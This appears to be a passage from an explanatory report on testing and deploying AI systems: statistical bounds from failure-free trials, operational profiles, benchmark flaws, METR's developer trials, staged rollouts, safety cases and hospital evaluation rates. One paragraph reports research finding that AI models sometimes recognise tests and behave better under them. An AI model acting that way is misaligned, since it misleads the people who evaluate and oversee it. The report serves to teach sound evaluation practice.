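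These results hold for the conditions the cars drove in. The IIHS found 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities without much snow, so it gives no direct evidence about icy motorways. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the gap may come from automatic emergency braking rather than better driving. Waymo cites an insurance study, made with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that compared its cars only with recent models and still found 90% fewer injury claims, so having newer cars seems to explain little of the difference. According to the IIHS, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so buyers of other companies'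 cars can't make the same check.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. The usual requirement for critical systems in passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that nobody can establish rates this low by testing.

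They consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. With a prior that represents this ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours but only a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand. To have a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut that to about 114 years, if the copies met suitably varied conditions.

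Fixing faults as testing reveals them doesn't make up for too little test evidence, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early and those that remain are rare and slow to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, increasing the testing nearly twelvefold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

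Engineers have evidence besides tests, but it is weaker for software than for bridges. A bridge that holds twice its intended load will probably hold the intended load, whereas software often fails on an unusual combination of inputs that a heavier load would not reveal. Even if a good development process has produced ten successful products in a row, the eleventh still has about an 8% chance of failing, by the rule applied earlier to 300 successes. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining all this evidence with a long test raises confidence, but not dramatically in Littlewood and Strigini's view.

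The argument is sound for the failure rates it covers, but it does not extend to ordinary software. Few uses of AI need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. If a billing assistant is allowed to fail on one reply in a hundred, running a few hundred tests is practical.

Strigini later helped develop a partial answer called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the result much too optimistic. The conservative method requires only a limited belief that an assessor can defend, and then uses the least favourable prior that fits it. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

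A simple version shows how it works. Suppose engineers are confident, with probability θ, that the failure rate is no higher than ε, which is lower than the target p. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly ε if they are right and only just above p if they are wrong, since a system that misses the target by a hair is the hardest bad system to expose. After n trials without failure, the odds that the system meets the target are at least

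(θ / (1 − θ)) × ((1 − ε) / (1 − p))^n

Let p be the human fatality rate and ε a tenth of it. If the engineers were 90% confident before any driving, about 76 million miles without a death would raise their confidence to 95%. If they started at 50%, they would need about 300 million miles, more than the simple bound. If they believed only that the car met the target, with no margin, ε would equal p and no amount of driving would change the odds.

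Good engineering evidence can reduce the driving needed by a factor of three or four, but not by a factor of thousands. With the same 90% confidence, the aircraft requirement would still call for about 830 million hours of testing. It is also hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in a machine-learning system. Nessler and colleagues point out that nobody can predict analytically what a large model will have learned, and that a model may fail on a case even when it handles several similar ones correctly.

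### Which cases the test contains

These calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases in use and occur in the same proportions. John Musa, a software engineer at Bell Labs, used the term "operational profile" for a list of the situations that arise in a system's use and how often each occurs. He argued that testers should draw their cases from this profile.

Suppose an assistant that reads invoices fails on 0.1% of easy ones, which are typed and have a standard layout, and on 10% of hard ones, which are scanned or handwritten. The supplier's test set contains 5% hard invoices. A company then uses the assistant in a department where 30% of invoices are hard.

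| | Share of hard invoices | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 5% | 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% | 0.6% |
| Use | 30% | 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 10% | 3.1% |

The assistant is equally good in both rows, and the supplier reported its result honestly. The failure rate is five times as high because the mix of invoices is different. Unlike in the earlier example of an untested condition, the supplier did test hard invoices, but only a few.

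A few successes on hard cases are weak evidence of reliability. If 5% of the invoices in a 300-invoice test are hard, the test includes only 15 hard ones. If the assistant reads all 15 correctly, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for hard invoices is still 18%. An assistant that actually fails on 10% of hard invoices has about a one in five chance of reading all 15 correctly, and about a 15% chance of getting through all 300 invoices without an error. After 300 successes, the company would calculate a 95% upper limit of 1% on the overall failure rate. But if hard invoices make up 30% of the company's work and the assistant fails on 18% of them, those failures alone produce an overall failure rate of 5.4%.

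The remedy takes little work if somebody records what kind of case each test was. The company can then apply its own proportions to the supplier's results, as the second row of the table does, without running new tests on easy invoices. It should concentrate its testing on hard ones. Ninety-nine hard invoices without an error would support an upper limit of 3% on their error rate. Since hard invoices make up 30% of the work, they would then add at most 0.9 percentage points to the overall rate. Nessler and colleagues accept deliberate oversampling of critical cases, provided the tester corrects for it when calculating the result.

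Building the profile is harder than using it. Past records show what people used to send, but people may send different things once a machine is doing the reading. Small mistakes about the share of hard cases matter most. In this example, each additional percentage point of hard invoices adds about 0.1 points to the overall failure rate, as much as the failure rate on easy ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn more generally that a program's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that in 1993 nobody had a method for predicting its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Splitting cases into types, as here, helps only with differences that somebody has identified.

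### What breaks the calculation

The formula counts independent trials, and test cases often come in groups. Suppose the 300 invoices come from ten customers, 30 from each, and every customer uses one template. If the assistant always succeeds or always fails on a given template, the company has really run ten trials, and the limit is 26%. Usually the truth lies somewhere between. Survey statisticians use a rough correction in which n cases, in groups of m, are worth

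n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 invoices are worth about 44, and the limit is 6.6%. Invoices from 290 more customers would therefore tell the company much more than another 290 invoices from the same ten. Running one prompt 300 times is the extreme case, because it measures how consistently a model handles that prompt and little else.

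Correlation also weakens a common safeguard, having a second model check the first. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two models each fail on 0.1% of easy invoices and 10% of hard ones, independently within each type. On the supplier's mix, each fails about 0.6% of the time. If their failures were fully independent, both would fail on about 0.0035% of invoices. They would actually both fail on about 0.05%, 14 times as often, because the joint failures are concentrated among the hard invoices. The second model still catches most of the first one's errors, but multiplying the two failure rates greatly exaggerates its value.

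A sample can also be unrepresentative because of how people chose it. A supplier's demonstration files are rarely chosen at random. Even a carefully built test set loses value once developers can see it. Nessler and colleagues call the idea of a fixed test set for certification a fallacy, because information about the set will reach the training process. They want testers to draw new random cases after the developers have finished the model. This is demanding, but a company deploying an AI system can often do it more easily than the developer, since it receives new cases every day.

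The calculation assumes a fixed system, but AI systems change often. If a supplier releases a new version every month and the company checks 1,000 cases on each, a year without failures gives an upper limit of 0.025% on the average failure rate across versions. The limit for the current version alone is 0.3%. Waymo's figures also combine many software releases. Waymo defends this by saying that smaller groups would give weaker statistics and that it assesses each release separately before putting it on the road. Combining versions is reasonable for judging whether the service has been safe so far, but applying the result to next month's version requires assuming that the update made nothing worse. Most updates probably don't make anything worse, so discarding the old evidence would be wasteful, but a company should at least rerun the cases that matter most.

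Errors in grading change the result too. If grading catches only half of the failures, 299 apparent successes support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate, not 1%. Public benchmarks have errors that lower scores and errors that raise them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Of the 138 problems audited, which models often failed, at least 59.4% (82 problems) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would raise their scores without making them better at new work. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The two kinds of error don't reliably cancel, and running more problems from the same set would reduce random error without correcting either of them.

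Behaviour may also change because of the test itself. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinics. One explanation is that doctors behave differently when they know they are in a study. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that AI models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better when they do. When testing changes behaviour, a run of successes is evidence about behaviour under test, and adding more trials does not fix that. Test cases that closely resemble real work reduce the problem, and so does checking a sample of real work afterwards.

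### How much evidence a decision needs

Nessler and colleagues argue that a test result is meaningless without a minimum standard, and that the standard should come from a risk analysis. A simple risk analysis compares the gain from using a system with the loss when it fails. If each use saves B minutes and each failure wastes L minutes, the system is worth using only when its failure rate is below B/L. The table is based on an assumed saving of one minute per use for an office agent.

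| What the agent does | Cost of a failure | Highest worthwhile failure rate | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a reply that the user reads | 5 minutes | 20% | 14 |
| Moves mail to a holding folder | 20 minutes | 5% | 59 |
| Deletes mail permanently | 8 hours | 0.21% | 1,437 |
| Pays invoices without limit | 1,000 hours | 0.0017% | about 180,000 |

These are minimum figures, because an agent with the highest worthwhile failure rate only breaks even. Still, they show that requiring a thousand tests before letting an agent suggest replies wastes effort, and that letting it delete mail after only 59 successes is a bad risk.

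An AI system needs far less test evidence when its mistakes can be undone. Replacing permanent deletion with a holding folder lowers the requirement from 1,437 successes to 59, and the change takes much less work than the 1,378 tests it saves. Capping payments also lowers the requirement. No ordinary company will run 180,000 tests of an invoice agent, but 1,437 are enough if it limits payments so that the loss from a mistake is worth no more than eight hours' work. For harm that nobody can undo or cap, such as a death, the company has to find the evidence or keep a person in charge of the decision.

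The standard also depends on how well the work is done now. If employees make mistakes on 3% of invoices, 99 tests without a failure support the claim that the agent makes no more mistakes than they do. Requiring evidence for a 0.1% error rate would take 2,995 tests, and employees would keep making mistakes on 3% of invoices in the meantime. Littlewood and Strigini, despite their doubts about testing, note that human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Kalra and Paddock warn that wrongly concluding that self-driving cars are no safer than people would needlessly prolong the dangers of human driving. A weaker system may still be an improvement where the alternative is no service, as for a patient with no specialist within reach.

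Comparing an agent's error rate with that of employees is fair only if both are measured on the same cases. Employees who make mistakes on 3% of all invoices might make them on 8% of the hard ones. Even when the average rates are equal, the risks can differ, because employees tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a fault in an agent can affect every invoice of a certain kind until somebody notices. An organisation that can't survive a hundred simultaneous errors therefore needs stronger evidence than the average suggests, or a limit on how many cases the agent handles before someone checks its work.

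People with different interests will reasonably ask for different amounts of evidence. Tate observes that a regulator protecting the public may tolerate less risk than a manufacturer or an insurer. Tate also observes that each decision before full use needs its own argument, because evidence that is good enough for a trial on a test range isn't good enough for release. If the agent fails, a supplier that loses a customer has a smaller L in the table than the customer who loses the money, so the organisation that will bear the loss should set the standard.

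Some uncertainty about the rarest and worst failures will remain when people have to decide whether to rely on a system. Kalra and Paddock expected this for self-driving cars. They concluded that pilot studies might be essential before widespread use, along with rules designed from the start to change as evidence arrives.

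## Staged trials before and after deployment

Some evidence about a system exists only once people are using it, so an organisation can't collect all the evidence before deployment. It can limit the damage by introducing the system in five stages: a test on past local data, a silent trial, a supervised pilot, a limited release, and full use with monitoring. Each stage exposes more real work to the system's mistakes. The organisation should decide beforehand which results would stop the rollout, because people who have spent months on a project can explain away bad results.

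Going through all five stages can take months, which delays the benefits of a system that works. A tool that suggests email subject lines can start with a pilot. The full sequence suits systems whose mistakes are serious or slow to appear, such as those that pay invoices or warn doctors about sepsis.

### Past local data and the silent trial

Suppose a company wants an assistant to read its invoices. It runs the assistant on 1,000 invoices from the past year, checks the results against the amounts it eventually paid, and counts the errors on each type of invoice. This is the cheapest form of local validation, which means testing a system on the data and in the workflow of the organisation that will use it. It can expose weaknesses that the supplier missed because it tested on other companies' invoices. If the assistant makes more errors than employees do on a common type, the company should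 stop, or exclude that type.

Testing a system on old records can make it look better than it is. An employee may have filled in a missing date weeks after an invoice arrived, so the assistant reads a more complete record than it would have received on the day.

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases and the organisation records its output, but nobody acts on it. The organisation measures accuracy, how many cases the system fails to process, how late its answers arrive and how many alerts it would have sent per shift. The organisation should stop the rollout if accuracy is clearly lower than on the old records, if answers arrive after people have made the decision, or if staff couldn't have followed up all the alerts.

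*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model developed to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 during development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than a coin flip. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side on which blocked kidneys occurred and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. If the hospital had gone straight from development to clinical use, doctors would have received worthless predictions. Abandoning the model after the first silent trial would also have been a mistake, because it could be repaired.

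This is a single example, and dramatic examples are more likely to reach a journal. Silent trials also show that some systems work. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model without showing staff its scores, and it did well overall.

A silent trial also can't affect what happens to the cases, because nobody handling them sees the output. Once doctors act on a warning, a patient who would have become ill may stay well, and the records will then count a correct warning as a false alarm. The silent trial may therefore be the last chance to measure accuracy without this distortion. A hospital has to decide in advance what the researchers should do if they notice a silent warning about a patient in danger.

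The zero-failure formula gives a minimum number of cases for either test. A silent trial also has to last long enough to include the conditions that matter, such as night shifts or the rush of invoices at the end of a quarter.

### The supervised pilot and METR's developers

A supervised pilot shows what people will do with the system, which neither earlier test does. A small group uses the system's output for real work, and a person checks each output before it takes effect. The organisation measures the quality of the finished work and the time it took, and compares both with similar work done without the system. It can also plant a few wrong outputs to see how many the reviewers catch. The rollout should stop if people do no better with the system than without it, or if they approve errors they would not have made alone.

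Many organisations only ask participants whether the tool helped, and a randomised trial of programmers shows why that isn't enough. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which was run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each.

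Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. At that rate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, while the developers would believe it had taken 48. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

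The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long they spent on each task and usually recorded their screens, so they probably hadn't lost track of time. But to say how much AI had helped, they had to imagine how long the same task would have taken without it, which people are bad at. The randomisation replaced that guess with a comparison of measured times.

The trial is good evidence that a pilot can fail even when it feels like a success to everyone in it. It is weak evidence that AI slows programmers down in general, because it covered experts using early 2025 tools on large, mature projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues caution against extending the result to other settings or later models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites randomised trials in which developers finished tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, although the 56% figure came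 from building a very basic web server.

### What happened when METR repeated the trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took ten returning developers 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, and METR considers both results unreliable.

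The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective. The missing tasks were likely those where AI would have helped most, so the true time saving is probably larger than measured. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their recorded times hard to interpret.

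METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and this seems right. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a description of current tools. The second trial's difficulties also show why an organisation should measure how long work takes without the system before people get used to having it, because afterwards they may refuse to go back.

Self-reported gains from AI have meanwhile grown much larger. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an elaborate chart. Seven respondents claimed at least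 a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating.

METR (2026) also used no comparison group. It had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code and estimate how long the work would have taken unaided. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The estimates cover only tasks that people chose to give the agent, and they replace the worker's guess about unaided time with a model's, so they can't establish how much time the agent saves either.

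According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), self-reports are the most common evidence about developers' productivity in research on coding tools. In a literature review titled *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig (2026) found positive effects more often in people's perceptions than in objective measurements.

A good pilot defines its tasks before anyone knows who will get the system, assigns the system at random where possible, and measures an outcome the organisation values. It also has to run long enough to show whether early gains last, since some of the studies that *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* reviews found large gains that faded after a few months. The pilot needs enough tasks as well. Even with 246 tasks, the 95% interval for METR's 19% slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, or about 18 points either way. With 60 similar tasks,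 the margin would have been about twice as wide, and the organisers could not have told whether the tool helped or harmed.

### Limited release

In a limited release, the system handles a small share of cases without a person checking each output. The company might let its assistant process invoices under £500 for one department. It then checks a random sample to measure how many errors get through, and tracks complaints and extra work for other teams. It could not measure these in the supervised pilot because reviewers were correcting the output. The company should return to full checking if the error rate in the sample exceeds its limit, or if a single error causes harm that it had assumed was impossible.

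A larger release is also more likely to reveal rare failures. Suppose a company handles 10,000 cases a day and the system fails badly in one case in 10,000. If the system handles 1% of the cases, it has about a 7% chance of failing this way in the first week. At 10% of the cases, the chance is 50%, and in full use such a failure is almost certain. This is a reason to expand in steps and pause at each one. The cases also need to be typical, since a release that starts with the most enthusiastic department and the tidiest files will look better than the next one.

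Some failures depend on scale. Waymo's procedure for dark traffic signals had worked in smaller power outages, and a backlog of requests formed only when a large outage affected many cars at once. A limited release can't reproduce that backlog, though the company can simulate many simultaneous requests.

### Monitoring in full use

After the full release, the organisation needs to notice if the system gets worse. Gradual change in its inputs or its performance is known as drift. Factories have long used a simple control rule for this kind of problem. Each week, someone checks n randomly chosen outputs. If the normal error rate is p, they investigate whenever the share of errors exceeds

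p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard deviation of the share of errors, so chance alone rarely pushes that share over the limit. If the invoice assistant normally makes errors on 3% of invoices and the company checks 200 a week, it expects six errors a week. The limit is 6.6%, so the company investigates when it finds 14 or more. A false alarm would occur about once in six years. If the true error rate doubled to 6%, the rule would have roughly a 32% chance of catching the change each week and would catch it in about three weeks on average. With only 50 checks a week, the same doubling would take about 13 weeks to catch.

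A rule with a fixed margin also prevents overreaction. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review of AI in US hospitals, describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC stayed around 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. A hospital that treated every dip as drift would have spent a lot of time investigating a fairly steady model.

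The control rule needs correct answers, which may arrive late. A hospital has to wait a month to learn whether a patient returned within 30 days, and a bank may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaulted. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a week, its error rate rises from 3% to 6%, and the correct answers take 12 weeks to arrive. If the control rule takes three more weeks to detect the increase, the system will have made about 450 extra errors before anyone investigates.

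The organisation can shorten the delay by tracking faster signals, such as the mix of inputs, the number of alerts, the share of cases the system rejects and how often people override it. If a hospital starts ordering lactate tests for every new patient, as in the earlier example, the share of patients with a test will jump within a day. But inputs often change harmlessly, and a system can get worse while these signals stay the same. So it also helps to have an expert judge a small random sample of cases without waiting for the final outcome.

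Some changes call for new tests even if the monitoring looks normal, including a new model version, a changed prompt or harness, wider permissions, new equipment, a different group of users, and the removal of a human check. The change determines which stage of testing to return to. For a new model version, the company can rerun its old invoices and then run the new version silently beside the current one for a few weeks. A department with different invoices may need to start again from its own past data. Companies that use a model over the internet should ask the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available, or the system may change without their knowledge.

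### The same stages for an AI agent

An agent takes actions, so each stage also has to limit what the agent can do. The table shows the stages for an email agent like Yue's.

| Stage | What the agent works on | What it may do | What should stop the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | A full-size copy of a mailbox, with past requests | Anything, inside the copy | It deletes anything before approval |
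| Silent trial | A live mailbox, with read-only access | Record what it would have done | It proposes more wrong moves than the limit allows |
| Supervised pilot | A few users' live mailboxes | Move mail to a holding folder after approval | Users approve planted mistakes, or a stop command fails |
| Limited release | One team's live mailboxes | Move mail to a holding folder without asking | Users can't restore mail, or restore too much of it |
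| Full use | All mailboxes | The same | The weekly sample exceeds the control limit |

Yue's weeks of testing on the toy inbox followed the first row, but the mailbox was too small. She then gave the agent access to a live mailbox, with permission to delete from it. Read-only access would have prevented the loss, whatever caused the agent to ignore her, and would have shown how it behaved in a mailbox of that size.

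Testers learn little about how an agent handles long tasks if they give it read-only access. An agent usually chooses its second step after seeing the result of the first, so if it can't move any mail, it never meets the situations its own actions would create. Silent trials of ordinary predictions don't have this drawback. In a realistic copy, the agent can act freely and see the results, but nobody answers its emails. Each test therefore covers some of what the other misses. Testers should also block the agent's other connections during a read-only trial, because it could otherwise send what it reads to someone else.

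Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and aviation. They propose that an organisation should match an agent's authority to how well the agent is tested, contained and overseen by people. More authority than these safeguards can support is dangerous, and much less creates needless work. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. It is a sensible guide to moving down the table, including for an organisation that still requires approval for every harmless action after a year of good results.

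### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Before full release, someone has to judge whether the organisation's test results, permission settings, pilot data and monitoring rules together show that the system is acceptably safe. A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It divides this main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

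UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to produce a safety case but largely leaves the choice of tests to them. It also calls for indicators that would show during use if a claim in the safety case is no longer true. AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, applies safety cases to machine-learning components. Developers define the component's role, set its safety requirements, and then justify the data, training, verification and deployment in turn.

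For the email agent, the main claim might be that it won't cause anyone to lose mail they need. Three smaller claims would support it:

- The agent can't delete mail permanently. The evidence is its permission settings and testers' failed attempts to make it delete something.
- Users can restore anything it moves. The evidence is a series of trial restorations.
- Users notice wrong moves before the holding folder empties itself after 30 days. The evidence is how many planted mistakes they found during the pilot.

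If users found only 60% of the planted mistakes, the main claim would fail, however good the other evidence was. The organisation could then keep the folder for a year, or have the agent send a weekly list of what it moved. Readers could easily miss this weakness in separate test reports, because each might look fine on its own.

The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued in 2011 that they invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and give less attention to contrary evidence. She recommended that engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

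In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise that never tested that assumption.

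Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, in a shorter form and under the name "risk cases". One bad example doesn't show that they work less well than checklists, which people can complete just as thoughtlessly. A written argument at least gives a critic specific claims to challenge. It is sensible to appoint such a critic, preferably someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, and to state what observation would refute each claim.

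### How often US hospitals check

Hospitals provide the best national figures on how many organisations test AI on their own data. Paige Nong and her co-authors analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that about 65% used predictive models, and that 61% evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that these tests used the health systems' own data.

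A federal brief by ASTP/ONC, the US health department's office for health technology, uses the same annual survey. It reports that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy in 2024, but that figure includes hospitals that had evaluated only a few of their models.

| Hospitals that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any model for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
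| Any model for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Nong's 61% and 44% are close to the 2023 figures for all or most models, so her team almost certainly used the stricter definition. The fair comparison is then 61% or 63% in 2023 against 71% in 2024. This is a real improvement, but it came from hospitals testing more of their models, and the share that tested any barely changed.

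*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives a lower figure from the 2024 survey, 65.6% for most or all models. It counts 1,752 hospitals as users of predictive models, compared with 1,587 in the brief. The additional hospitals are probably those whose models aren't built into their records software. If few of them test their models, that would explain most of the gap.

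*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models after deployment in 2024. That matches the brief's figure for hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, but 79% monitored at least some.

In 2024, only about 3% of hospitals said they had evaluated none of their models for accuracy, but another 15% answered "don't know". A hospital that doesn't know whether anyone tested a model is in much the same position as one that knows nobody did. The answers are also self-reported and don't cover the quality of the evaluations, so a hospital could count a brief check from three years ago. The question accepted tests on data from the hospital "or health system", so a hospital could also say yes because of a test at a larger one in the same group.

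In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had evaluated all or most models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The wording of the question probably accounts for part of that gap. The independents had not improved from 44% in 2023. Rates were also lower among rural hospitals (60%), government-owned hospitals (53%) and those that didn't use the leading records vendor (52%). Nong told McDill that better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and test them in-house, while poorer ones buy products designed for patients who may be very different from their own. Poorer hospitals may therefore have the greatest need for testing, even though they are the least able to do it.

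Small hospitals also have too few cases to evaluate a model quickly, a problem that money alone won't solve. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 3.3%, as in the study by Tuttle and colleagues, will have about 33 cases a year. If a model catches 62% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so after a year the hospital still can't tell a good model from a mediocre one. Several similar hospitals could combine their data, or a regional body could run the tests for them. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that Nong's team called for technical support with evaluation.

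Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recorded consultations. Testing the accuracy of a sepsis score is of little help in checking whether such a note left out an allergy, so hospitals that had learned to evaluate predictive models still had to learn new methods.

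### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them, and it names automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and providers must declare its accuracy in the instructions. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent and trained people, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Where they control the input data, they must also ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

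None of these articles requires a user to run a silent trial, although the duty on input data would be hard to meet without some local testing. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology comes closer to describing staged trials. It recommends that organisations demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of use, document how far the results generalise, monitor systems in operation and be able to switch them off.

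The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* explains that manufacturers of AI that counts as a medical device must submit evidence of safety and efficacy to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell it. FDA guidance from December 2024 lets manufacturers get certain changes approved in advance if they describe the changes, how they will test them and what effects the changes could have. Draft guidance from January 2025 also recommends plans for monitoring performance after sale. These documents are addressed to manufacturers, so a hospital that buys an authorised device still has to decide whether to test it on its own patients.

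Many hospital models fall outside these rules because they aren't medical devices. These include tools for scheduling and billing, and some software that gives clinicians recommendations whose basis they can review. MedTech Dive notes that Nong's study didn't show how many of the models in use were devices. For models that aren't devices, pressure to test comes mostly from voluntary schemes. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI that covers the monitoring and validation of safety performance.
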